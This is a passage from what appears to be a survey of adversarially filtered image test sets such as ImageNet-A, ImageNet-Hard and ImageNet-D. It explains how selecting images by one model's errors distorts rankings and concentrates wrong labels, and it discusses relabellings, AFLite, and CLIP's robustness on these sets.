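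Each method can find failures only among the images its source supplies. Wiles and colleagues note that their search can show that failures exist but not that they are absent, and this is also true of the other methods. A generator asked for a lawnmower will almost never produce one falling from the sky, although ImageNet contains such a photograph. Gao and colleagues expect retrieval to work poorly for medical or satellite images, and retrieval also gets worse as descriptions become more complicated.

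A test set that depends on the network under test is efficient for repairing that network but unfair for comparing it with others. ImageNet-D, LANCE and AdaVision also depend, less visibly, on CLIP, which supplies three of ImageNet-D's four filter models, checks LANCE's edits and retrieves AdaVision's images. If CLIP fails to recognise a banana in a picture, AdaVision is unlikely to retrieve that picture for "banana", so the user is unlikely to find out whether the network under test fails on it too. ImageNet-D, by contrast, consists entirely of images that CLIP misclassifies. Failures that a network shares with CLIP are therefore probably too rare among the images AdaVision finds and too common in ImageNet-D.

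## How choosing images by one model's errors distorts scores and rankings

ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-D consist of images that particular models got wrong, and researchers use all three to compare other models. Such a comparison can mislead even when every label is correct. Suppose two equally good classifiers, A and B, label the same 100 images:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
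| A right | 70 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 10 |

Suppose classifiers A and B each score 80% on the same 100 images, and 10 of their errors are on the same images. If researchers keep only the 20 images that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If they keep the 20 that B got wrong instead, the scores are reversed. Either choice makes one classifier look far better, although both are equally accurate on the full set.

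### What a filtered score measures

Let $e_F$ be the share of all images that the filter model $F$ gets wrong, and $b$ the share that both $F$ and another model $G$ get wrong. After filtering, $G$'s score is its accuracy on the images where $F$ failed:

$$P(G\text{ right}\mid F\text{ wrong}) = \frac{e_F-b}{e_F} = 1-\frac{b}{e_F}.$$

The score therefore depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. If the errors are unrelated, $b=e_F e_G$, where $e_G$ is $G$'s own error rate, and $G$ keeps its ordinary accuracy of $1-e_G$. In the example, A and B would then share 4 errors, and B would still score 80% after filtering with A. But they share 10, so B scores 50%.

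Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, measured how much a ResNet-50's errors overlap with those of many other models. They counted the share $d$ of images that only one of two models gets right. If both models have error rate $e$, their shared errors are $b=e-d/2$, so the second model scores $d/(2e)$ on the images the first gets wrong. Among models with ImageNet accuracies of 74% to 78%, $d$ was smallest when the second model was the same network trained from a different random start. It was larger for a different architecture, larger still for a different training objective, and largest for different training data. Keeping only the images that one ResNet-50 gets wrong will therefore lower the scores of other ResNet-50s the most and those of models trained on other data the least, even if their ordinary accuracy is the same.

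One of their pairs shows roughly how large the effect is. The ResNet-50 scored 76.5%, ALIGN, a model trained to match images with text, scored 75.5% zero-shot, and combining their predictions gave 83.4%. If the combination is right only where at least one of the two is, ALIGN must be right on at least 29% of the ResNet-50's errors, and the ResNet-50 on at least 32% of ALIGN's. A test set containing only one model's errors would therefore give that model 0% and the other about 30% or more, although their scores on the full set differ by only one point.

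The choice of filter also affects which subjects remain. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that a CLIP model did better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 on nature. A ResNet-50 filter will therefore remove relatively more animals and plants than a CLIP filter would.

### The bend in the ImageNet-A scores

Hendrycks and colleagues' baseline, a fresh ResNet-50, took no part in selecting the images for ImageNet-A, but its 2.17% accuracy was almost as low as that of the filter models. Part of the reason is the strict screen, which required two networks to fail on ten crops each. When Wiles and colleagues instead kept generated images that one ResNet-50 had misclassified, a second ResNet-50 got 22% of them right.

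Weaker networks did hardly worse than the fresh ResNet-50. AlexNet scored 1.77%, which is 0.4 points (30 photographs) behind, compared with about 20 points on ImageNet. Some weaker networks even scored higher than stronger ones. AlexNet beat ResNet-18 (1.15%), and VGG16 (2.63%) beat both ResNet-34 (1.87%) and ResNet-50, although each of these ResNets is more accurate on ImageNet than the network that beat it. A penalty for resembling the filter models would produce this pattern, but the evidence is slight because there was only one trained copy of most of these networks.

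In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared the accuracy of 204 models on ImageNet with their accuracy on other test sets. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each further point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2, which were not filtered by model errors, accuracy instead follows a single trend from the weakest models to the strongest, with $r^2$ values of 0.95 and 1.00 on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%.

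The formula above predicts a bend if errors are nested, meaning that the more accurate of two models fails only on images that the less accurate one also gets wrong. The share of joint errors $b$ is then the smaller of the two error rates, and

$$P(G\text{ right}\mid F\text{ wrong}) = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{e_G}{e_F}\right).$$

Every model weaker than the filter scores zero, and a stronger one gains $1/e_F$ points for each point of ordinary accuracy above the filter's, where $e_F$ is the filter's error rate. If the filter is wrong on 10% of images, each of those points adds ten points to the score, so a model that is wrong on 8% scores 20% and one that is wrong on 5% scores 50%.

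This is close to the slope that Taori and colleagues measured, but partly by luck, because real errors are only roughly nested and the ImageNet-A photographs came from other sources and passed a stricter screen. Taori and colleagues also fitted separate lines on either side of ResNet-50, so they chose where to put the bend rather than estimating it. The near-chance scores below the bend don't depend on that choice. The steep rise above it means that ImageNet-A exaggerates later progress as well as the original weakness.

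Where errors are less nested, filtering can reverse a ranking. Results from Taesiri and colleagues come close to reproducing the example of A and B with real models:

| Test set | Filter model | ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| ObjectNet | None | 36.2% | 66.3% |
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 71.3% |
| ImageNet-Hard | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 14.7% | 1.9% |

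The two models are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but each does far worse than the other on the set of images chosen because a model of its own kind misclassified them. Selection does not explain the whole gap on ImageNet-A, since CLIP also leads by 30 points on ObjectNet, whose images were not chosen by model errors.

### AFLite: removing the easiest examples

ImageNet-A keeps only the photographs that were hardest for its filter models. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes the easiest examples in rounds. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it to filter a set of language puzzles. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) developed its theory and applied it to ImageNet.

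The aim is to find a large subset of the data on which a simple classifier can achieve as little as possible with a given set of features. There are too many subsets to check them all, so AFLite approximates the answer:

1. Train a network on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the network to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers, its features. These stay fixed, which makes AFLite cheaper than earlier methods that retrained a network in every round.
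2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier on the features of the training part and let it predict the labels of the held-out part. Repeat this for many splits (64 for ImageNet).
3. Give each example $i$ a predictability score $\tilde p(i)=c_i/n_i$, where $c_i$ is how many of its $n_i$ held-out predictions were right.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, and return to step 2. Stop when the set reaches its target size or when too few examples score above a threshold.

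Le Bras and colleagues first tried AFLite on artificial data, in which 75% of the points had extra features that revealed the class. Filtering lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier, which relied on those features, from 83.5% to 50.7%. The accuracy of a more flexible classifier, which could also learn the intended rule, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite can evidently remove a shortcut that is easy to read from the features. In photographs, however, the shortcuts aren't labelled, and Le Bras and colleagues concede that the method may also remove examples that are simply easy.

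For ImageNet, they filtered the images using features from an EfficientNet-B7 trained on 20% of the training images, until 40% of ImageNet was left. They trained eight networks on the filtered images and tested them on validation images filtered with AFLite. As a control, they trained each network on a random 40% of ImageNet. The table shows four of the eight networks, and its last column gives the difference between the random and filtered results.

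| Network | All of ImageNet | Random 40% | Filtered 40% | Loss from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.3% | 69.6% | 50.2% | 19.4 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% | 15.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 68.9% | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% | 17.7 |

Compared with training on all of ImageNet, the EfficientNets lose 21 to 26 points and the ResNets 27 to 32, even though an EfficientNet did the filtering. The ResNets lose more partly because having fewer training images hurts them more. Compared with training on the random 40%, the EfficientNets lose 15 to 19 points and the ResNets 18 to 19. All eight networks rank in the same order on the filtered images as on the random 40%.

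AFLite made ImageNet much harder without clearly disadvantaging the architecture used for filtering. Removing easy images may distort rankings less than keeping only the hardest ones. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selecting test images, because the networks had also trained on filtered images and could adapt to them. Most networks tested on ImageNet-A had not trained on similarly filtered images.

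Le Bras and colleagues also tested whether training on filtered images produces better classifiers. EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A when trained on the filtered images, 8.5% when trained on the random 40%, and 20.6% when trained on all of ImageNet. Filtering helped slightly compared with random selection, but the number of images mattered more.

### Eighteen filter models on language tasks

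In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects by filtering only the test examples. They trained the models they compared on ordinary data, and changed AFLite so that its linear classifiers never learned from test examples. They used 18 language models as filters and tested all 18 on each filtered set. Two of the four tasks involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the other two were multiple-choice questions that require common sense. These results come from text, so they may not hold in the same form for images.

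Stronger filters generally produced lower scores. On MNLI, one of the sentence tasks, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would give 33%.

The models' ranking also changed from filter to filter. Some of this is noise, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few answers can move a model several places. But there was also a consistent bias, since almost every model fell several places when the filter came from the same pretrained model, and none rose. On the commonsense tasks, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though their exact order depended on the filter.

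The filters also tended to select examples that people disagree about. Five people had labelled each MNLI test example, and their average agreement was 88.5% on the full set but 73.2% after filtering with the strongest model. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

For images, the corresponding experiment would filter one pool of photographs separately with many different classifiers, then rank all the classifiers on each filtered set. *Hard or Mislabeled?* comes close. It applies hundreds of screens to ImageNet's validation set, but examines their effect on label quality. The AFLite experiment and the comparison of ResNet-50 with CLIP each cover part of the question. The details may well differ between images and text. Hendrycks and colleagues note that filtered text does not reliably fool even weaker models, while ImageNet-A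 photographs fool both weaker and stronger networks.

### Finding failures without ranking models

Hendrycks and colleagues present ImageNet-A as evidence of weaknesses that models share, which doesn't require ranking the models fairly. Keeping only the images that one model gets wrong is an efficient way to find failures. The filter model's score of zero is a problem only if someone treats it as a measure of that model's accuracy.

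*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) supports the view that models share many weaknesses. For each class, it compares a model's accuracy on the images with the strongest misleading cues to its accuracy on those with the weakest. Classes with a large gap for one model tended to have a large gap for others, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of diverse models. One model's gaps therefore account for about half of the variation in another's, so a good deal of the variation is specific to each model.

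Taori and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that filtering can create test sets that are hard only for a particular class of existing models. Their example from language is Swag, a filtered test of common sense unrelated to the vision network of the same name described earlier. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

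Both positions can be right about ImageNet-A, which exposed failures common to the networks of 2019 but gave little indication of how long those failures would last. The defence also doesn't apply to Hendrycks and colleagues' conclusion about better architectures, because that conclusion depends on ranking models.

### Ways to reduce the distortion

Researchers can filter with several dissimilar models, but the result depends on how they combine them. If they keep only images that all the filter models get wrong, every filter model scores zero, and closely related models will probably do badly too. In the example, this leaves 10 images and a score of 0% for both A and B. On ImageNet's validation set, *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that one ResNet-50 misclassifies a quarter of the images, while 66 classifiers all misclassify only 3.8%. Wrong labels account for 28% of the ResNet-50's errors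 and 61% of the errors shared by all 66 classifiers. Adding filter models therefore selects failures that more models share, but a larger proportion of those images are mislabeled.

The opposite rule is to drop only the images that all the models get right. In the example, this leaves 30 images, on which A and B both score 33%. The rule can't change the ranking of the models used, because it takes the same number of correct answers from each. If all of them are right on a share $c$ of the images, a model with accuracy $a$ scores

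$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

on the rest. The gaps between models widen and their order stays the same. A model that joins the comparison later gets a small advantage, because it may have failed on some of the removed images and those failures no longer count. The resulting set is also much less hard, which may be a price worth paying if the purpose is to compare models.

Phang and colleagues suggest combining different filter models or weighting the results from different filtered sets. They expect this to take more resources and make rankings steadier, but not to solve the problem of examples that people disagree about. They also advise against judging a set's difficulty by a filter model's own score.

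Leaving the filter models out of the comparison is easy and sensible but not enough, as the newly trained ResNet-50's 2.17% accuracy shows. Closely related models would have to be left out too, and there is no clear point at which models stop being related. For ImageNet-A, excluding every network trained on ImageNet would remove most of the models that the set was made to test.

An unfiltered control would be more useful. For dragonflies, ImageNet-A could have included a random sample of the 81,413 downloaded photographs, checked by hand in the same way as the 80 selected. The drop in a model's accuracy from the control to the selected set would then measure the effect of the filter separately from that of the new source. Readers could also rank models on the control. Reporting the share of photographs that survive the filter would also help readers interpret a low score. If 11% survive,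 a model that is right on 2% of the survivors and 98% of the rest is right on about 87% of the pool.

Researchers can also keep all the images and report results by difficulty level. They could sort the images by how many of a varied group of models get them wrong, then give each model's accuracy and the number of images at each level. In the example, A and B both score 100% on the 70 images that neither gets wrong, 50% on the 20 that one gets wrong and 0% on the remaining 10. The two models remain tied, and readers can calculate their overall accuracy. The hardest level will still contain many wrong labels, and it will reflect any weaknesses the models in the group share.

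Difficulty levels based on the viewing times that Mayo and colleagues measured would not depend on any model. Measuring these times took about 42 human judgements per photograph, so ImageNet's validation set would need roughly 2.1 million.

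## Wrong labels among the images that models fail

A failure screen also keeps photographs whose labels are wrong, because a model that recognises the object will disagree with the label. For example, a collection might contain 1,000 photographs, 50 of them with wrong labels, and the filter model might name the object correctly 90% of the time and never give one of the wrong labels. The model then misclassifies about 95 of the 950 correctly labelled photographs and disagrees with all 50 wrong labels. The screen keeps these 145 photographs, and 34% of them have a wrong label, compared with 5% of the original collection. This share is larger when the filter model is more accurate. If the model is right 98% of the time, the screen keeps only 69 photographs, and 72% of them have a wrong label.

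Measuring this on real images requires knowing which labels are wrong. ImageNet's validation set is the obvious choice because two teams have relabelled it.

### Two relabellings of ImageNet

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) produced a set of labels called Reassessed Labels (ReaL). Six models proposed classes for each photograph. If the models all agreed with the original label, the team kept it without review, which settled about half the photographs. For the other 24,889, five crowd workers judged whether each proposed class was present. The team discarded the 3,163 photographs for which no class passed. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of a photograph's ReaL labels. By that measure, ImageNet's original labels scored 90.0%, and two of the models tested scored slightly higher.

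ReaL cannot include an object that no model proposed, and it retains any wrong label that all the models reproduce. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) started again from the photographs to make a set called ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators, who worked through the classes in related groups. Before labelling a class, the annotators studied its photographs and wrote a definition to fit them. They then drew a box around every object that stood out on first viewing and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. The team originally planned to box every object, but the results depended on how hard each annotator looked.

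By this count, about 12% of the original labels are wrong. That includes the labels of the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from the 1,000 classes. A third of the photographs have more than one valid label. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others take research to confirm. For example, one snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" is a sidewinder, which the team confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

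Volkov and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The annotators are all European and are not wildlife experts. They could see models' predictions while they worked, which may have influenced them, and a second round of checking is still under way. The error rate also depends on how the classes are defined. The class "tiger cat" contains tabbies, oncillas and tigers, and the team preferred to rename such a class rather than discard its pictures. With dictionary definitions, the error rate would probably be higher.

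The two relabellings often disagree about which labels are wrong, so a figure for wrong labels depends on who did the relabelling. Of the 48,912 photographs on which ReImageNet gives a clear verdict, 3,008 have a wrong label according to both, 2,402 according to ReImageNet alone and 4,448 according to ReaL alone. They agree on 86% of photographs, but mostly because most labels are right. Corrected for chance, as in the earlier comparison of people and networks, their agreement is only about 0.39.

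### The photographs that 66 classifiers all get wrong

In the single-author preprint *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Haolin Guo ran 103 public classifiers as filter models, using ReImageNet as the main reference and ReaL as a check. Sixty-six of them, all trained with ImageNet labels, all misclassify the same 1,892 photographs. ReImageNet gives a clear verdict on 1,833 of these, and 61% of those 1,833 have a wrong label, which is the figure given earlier. Among all photographs with a clear verdict, the share is 11.1%. With ReaL as the reference, the figures are 69% and 15.7%.

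Guo describes the effect of a screen with a short formula. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels before screening, $f$ the share of all images that survive, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

There are 5,410 wrong labels among the 48,912 photographs, which gives $\pi \approx 11.1\%$. About 1,118 of the 1,833 survivors have a wrong label, so $c = 1{,}118/5{,}410 \approx 20.7\%$, and $f = 1{,}833/48{,}912 \approx 3.75\%$. Therefore

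$$\theta \approx \frac{0.111 \times 0.207}{0.0375} \approx 0.61.$$

The other 715 or so survivors are correctly labelled. They make up only 1.6% of the 43,502 correctly labelled photographs, so a wrongly labelled photograph is about 13 times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one.

Nearly four fifths of the wrong labels are filtered out because at least one of the 66 classifiers gives the wrong label as its answer. That never happened in the example of 1,000 photographs. Real classifiers may do it because their training labels came from the same process and contain similar errors. Beyer and colleagues found evidence that classifiers learn the labelling patterns of that process. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Choosing at random among the valid labels would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time, but one strong network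 matched it 71% of the time.

Of the 1,833 remaining photographs, a further 26% have a correct label but show several objects from the list. A hard test set is supposed to collect photographs that have a correct label and show a single object that no classifier names. Only about 200 of the 1,833 (11%) qualify.

Guo also ranked all the photographs by how much probability the 66 classifiers gave to the original label, a common way to search for label errors. Guo then took as many of the lowest-ranked photographs as had survived the screen. Of these, 58% had a wrong label, and 77% had also survived the screen. A strict failure screen is thus very similar to a tool for finding label errors, but its users put the photographs it selects into the test set.

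The 61% figure may be inaccurate. ReImageNet's annotators saw models' predictions, so they may have sided with the models against the original label too often. AI coding agents ran the experiments and analyses under Guo's direction, and Guo did not release the code or data with the preprint. But the gap between 61% and 11% is far too large for a mild bias to explain, and it also appears with ReaL.

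### How the share grows as a screen gets stricter

A screen gets stricter if more models have to fail, or if each model has to fail on more random crops. Guo applied 462 such screens to the validation set and found that the share of wrong labels depends mainly on how many photographs survive. One curve fits them all with an average error of 1.4 percentage points:

$$\theta \approx 1.3\,\pi f^{-0.47}.$$

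Each time the number of images that the models still fail halves, the share of wrong labels among them rises by a factor of about 1.4. For a single ResNet-50, this relationship gives roughly the measured 28%. For all 66 classifiers it gives 67%, 6 percentage points too high. Fitting separate curves for adding models and adding crops is slightly more accurate, and the predictions below use those curves.

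The curves also fit models that weren't used to create them. The average error was 2.4 points both for screens built from 22 zero-shot models that match images with text and for screens built from 14 models pretrained on very large collections. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one family of models, but all of these screens used the same 50,000 photographs.

Zooming, the method behind ImageNet-Hard, raises the share of wrong labels more slowly, by a factor of 1.24 per halving. It gives the model 324 chances to match the label, which helps it match wrong labels too. Among photographs where a ResNet-50 doesn't predict the label in the standard crop, it does so in at least one view for 90% of the correctly labelled ones and 78% of the wrongly labelled ones. Guo suggests that a crop may show something that resembles the wrong class. With that many attempts, some matches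 are probably also due to luck.

The curve was less accurate on other collections. For the images in ImageNet-V2 that all 66 classifiers get wrong, it predicted 46% wrong labels, but a human relabelling found 67%. When Guo used two multimodal models as judges, the share was only 53%, slightly below what the curve predicts from their own figures, so the size of the error depends on which judgements are used as the reference. On CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of test labels are wrong, yet the strictest screens left between 13 and 36 images, about half of them mislabelled. Classifiers rarely miss a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image, so few such images survive the screens, as with the 98% filter model in the example. The same could happen on ImageNet as models improve.

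### Replaying three published screens

Guo also applied the selection rules of three published test sets to ImageNet's validation photographs, whose label errors are known. The results show how each rule affects the rate of wrong labels in those photographs. They don't give the rate in the published sets, which contain different images that people also checked by hand.

| Rule | Photographs that survive | Wrong labels, measured | Wrong labels, predicted |
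|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D: four models fail | 10.8% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet-Hard: CLIP fails in all 324 views | 3.3% | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-A: a ResNet-50 fails on ten crops, 200 classes | 2.3% | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| The same rule with all 1,000 classes | 6.9% | 28% | 32% |

The curve is badly wrong for ImageNet-A's rule, and the last row shows why. A network that can choose only among 200 classes can't confuse a photograph with any of the other 800, so many photographs drop out of the survivors. Those that drop out seem to include about the same proportion of wrong labels as the survivors did before, so the screen becomes three times as strict without raising the share of wrong labels among the photographs that remain.

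Hendrycks and colleagues chose their 200 classes carefully, which had already lowered the share of wrong validation labels from 11.1% overall to 6.5%. Among the images that the rule keeps, the share rises to 24%. In the correctly labelled images that remain, the object typically covers 21% of the picture, compared with 44% for all photographs of these classes. This fits the cropping experiments, which showed that many ImageNet-A photographs are hard because the object is small.

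### Wrong labels in the released sets

About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet, so Guo could match 5,646 of its images to validation photographs and look up their ReImageNet labels. Of the 5,464 images with a clear verdict, 32% have no correct label in ImageNet-Hard.

This is well below the 54% in the replay. The checks by Taesiri and colleagues, which removed 2,280 images, probably account for some of the difference. Corrupted pictures may account for more, because a damaged copy can be hard to recognise even if its label is right. Most of the 5,646 images are probably copies with added fog, blur or similar damage, since CLIP fails in every view on only about 1,600 clean validation photographs. However, Guo's comparison of small thumbnails classed 4,551 of the 5,646 as unchanged.

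One volunteer judged 200 images from the other half of ImageNet-Hard without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 143 and found 41% of them wrongly labelled, with a 95% interval of 33% to 48%. The rate was highest for ObjectNet photographs, at 66% of 32. But ObjectNet's labels come from the instructions given to the photographers, so many of those labels may be correct even though nobody could recognise the objects. The earlier estimate of about 36% for the whole of ImageNet-Hard combines this half with the half from ImageNet.

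The same volunteer judged 200 photographs from ImageNet-A. Of the 140 with a clear answer, 10% had a wrong label (interval 5% to 16%). That is no higher than the rate in ImageNet as a whole, but the interval includes 13%, twice the 6.5% found in the same 200 classes. The other 60 photographs were unclear. The share across all 200 would be 7% if all 60 were labelled correctly and 37% if all 60 were labelled wrongly. The volunteer missed 4 of 14 test images known to have a wrong label, so the true share may be somewhat above 10%.

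Months of manual selection may explain why ImageNet-A's label error rate is so much lower than the 24% in the replay. Its photographs also came from different sources, whose labels may have been more or less accurate to begin with. Nobody has measured the label error rate of the images that remained before the manual selection, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

Volkov and colleagues estimated ImageNet-A's errors without relabelling it. They took the 3,541 photographs on which two dissimilar models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, give the same answer. That answer differs from the label in 14.8% of cases. On ImageNet photographs of the same classes, answers on which the two models agree are wrong in only 2.57% of cases, according to ReImageNet. Attributing the difference to wrong labels gives

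$$(0.1480 - 0.0257)\times 3{,}541 \approx 433$$

photographs, or 5.8% of the set. They call this a lower bound, but it assumes that the two models are as reliable on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet. For photographs chosen because networks misread them, that is doubtful, and any extra mistakes the models share would count as label errors.

ImageNet-O has the opposite kind of error. Its images should show nothing from the 1,000 classes, but Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found an object from those classes in 20% of them, according to Guo. If a network confidently recognises such an object, the test wrongly counts that as a failure. If 400 of the 2,000 images do show one of the classes, even a perfect detector would score only about 87% on the measure described earlier. The ResNet-50's score of 16.2% is too far below this for wrong labels to be the main reason. Wrong labels would have a greater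 effect on a comparison between two good detectors.

### Reviewing a strong model's mistakes one by one

Researchers can also start from a model's mistakes and check each one. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) did this for a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters. They used 20,000 validation photographs for which an earlier team had listed several acceptable labels, and the model still appeared to get 676 wrong.

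Five of the researchers looked at the photographs, consulted class definitions and other examples, and discussed any disagreement. In one case they confirmed that a yellow car was a taxi by identifying a bridge in the background and looking up that city's taxis. They judged that 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes, or 44%, were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was right or debatable or the original label was at fault. This raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. When they reviewed the new answers of a second, stronger model, 92 of 198 were acceptable or involved a faulty label.

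This kind of review can hardly lower a model's score, because the reviewers checked only photographs that the model seemed to get wrong and never saw wrong labels that it had matched. Wrong labels also don't explain all the failures. Of the 378 remaining mistakes, about 40% were "major" ones that would be obvious to anyone familiar with the classes, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

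Vasudevan and colleagues built a hard test set, ImageNet-M, from these major mistakes. They tested three more models, chosen to differ in how they were trained, on the same photographs and kept the 68 on which at least three of the four models made a major mistake. They also tried to list every acceptable label for each photograph. ImageNet-M shows how few images may be left when a failure screen includes a thorough label check, but this method doesn't remove the bias against filter models. The vision transformer scores zero, while most older networks, as far back as AlexNet, get between 10 and 25 of the photographs right. The best newer model got 42 right.

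### What correcting the labels changes

Wrong labels affect scores less than their number suggests, at least on ImageNet-Hard. Guo rescored the half that comes from ImageNet in two ways. Adding the ReImageNet labels to the accepted answers raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this method still counts a wrong original label as correct. Accepting only the ReImageNet labels raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.3% on the 4,767 images that have at least one, a change small enough to be chance.

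About 26% of the model's apparent errors became correct, but this gain was nearly offset because about 13% of its apparent successes became errors, as it had predicted an object that is not in the picture. On the 697 images that contain nothing from the 1,000 classes, the same model had matched the original label about half the time. Either it has learned the habits of ImageNet's labellers very well, or ReImageNet's annotators were sometimes too strict, or both.

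The ranking of the 103 models hardly changed, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. CLIP ViT-L/14, whose errors were used to select the images, rose only from last place to 101st under the more generous scoring. Correcting the labels therefore does little to reduce the other distortion, caused by using one model as the filter.

Label errors can matter more when researchers compare types of model. Across ImageNet-Hard, zero-shot models scored on average 3.7 points below what their ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicts. After the labels were corrected, they scored 2.1 points above it. But for half the images, the corrections came from the two multimodal judges, whose list of options came partly from a model that matches images with text. On the half that people relabelled, zero-shot models scored on average 12.5 points below the prediction before correction and 8.4 points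 below it afterwards.

### Checks before release

Anyone building a test set with a failure screen can first run the same screen on ImageNet's relabelled validation set, with all 1,000 classes allowed, and count how many of the images it keeps have wrong labels. If 50% do, the new set will need heavy checking. The curve is less useful here because it was off by 10 points on average on both ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.

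The new images themselves still need checking, even after a replay. A random sample of about 320 images that survive the screen is enough to estimate an error rate near 30% to within 5 percentage points. The checkers should see the likely alternative classes next to the label, because "passenger car" looks acceptable to someone who doesn't know that "school bus" is also on the list. They should be able to answer "unclear", and the test set's makers should report how often they do. The same people could also check the unfiltered control sample proposed earlier, which would show how much of the error rate comes from the screen.

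Multimodal models cannot yet safely replace people in checking labels. Guo's two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, together found about two thirds of the wrong labels that the volunteer had marked in the second half of ImageNet-Hard, but only 1 of 14 in ImageNet-A. Builders who use such judges should first measure the judges' errors on images of the same kind.

If the budget allows, it is better to check every selected image and drop those with doubtful labels. Guo tried this with 5,735 validation photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong. Both relabellings confirm a single, correct label for only 444 of them. The 36 models that were not used to select the photographs averaged 22% accuracy on the full selection, 44% on the confirmed photographs and 79% on ordinary ImageNet. The confirmed photographs are still hard, but the unchecked selection would have made the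 models look much worse than they are. It would also have changed their ranking, moving one model eight places.

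## Hard sets for classifiers trained on web-scale data

The best network in Hendrycks and colleagues' original tests classified 28.2% of ImageNet-A correctly. CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text, classifies 71.3% correctly. CLIP may be much better at recognising difficult objects, but the photographs may also be less unusual for it, because the web contains many more kinds of picture than ImageNet does.

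### Comparing an image with class names

A CLIP-style model consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers $v$, and the other turns a text into a list $t$ of the same length. Training brings each image's list close to that of its own text and moves it away from those of other texts. To classify an image, someone writes a description for each class, such as "an image of a lynx". The model scales all the lists to length 1 and computes the probability of each class $y$, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) sets out:

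$$p_y = \frac{\exp(v\cdot t_y/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(v\cdot t_j/\tau)}.$$

Here $v\cdot t_y$ measures how similar the image is to the description, and $\tau$ controls how much small differences count. If an image has a similarity of 0.28 to "lynx" and 0.25 to "Persian cat", and $\tau$ is 0.01, the odds favour "lynx" by $e^{3}$, or about 20 to 1.

Anyone can change CLIP's list of classes by writing new names, but the wording of the names affects its answers. *From What to How* (2025) finds more than 220 failures of four kinds: names with two meanings ("crane" can be a bird or a machine), compound names ("Egyptian cat"), text visible in the image, and misleading visual cues. Its tests include 50 of the cues that Neuhaus and colleagues found in ImageNet. Misleading visual cues affected CLIP less than they affected linear classifiers, but CLIP did much worse with ambiguous names and with text in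 images. A test set that targets only the background shortcuts of ImageNet-trained networks would not reveal these two weaknesses.

### What raised the scores

| Model | Training images | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million, ImageNet-1k | 0.2% | 36.2% |
| ResNet-50 with ImageNet-21K pretraining | About 14 million | 11.4% | – |
| DeiT-base | 1.3 million, ImageNet-1k | 28.2% | – |
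| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 1.3 million, ImageNet-1k | 44.7% | – |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million, from the web | 71.3% | 66.3% |

EfficientNet-B7 reached 44.7% on ImageNet-A after training on ImageNet alone, so more training data can't be the only reason accuracy on that test set has risen. Higher resolution doesn't explain CLIP's 30-point lead over ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, because both models received images of 224 × 224 pixels.

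*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, where they come from, the text used in training, the text used to name the classes, and the training objective. It compares models by effective robustness, which adjusts for differences in ordinary accuracy. Most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about 6.

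Earlier experiments had already ruled out the number of images alone as the cause, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

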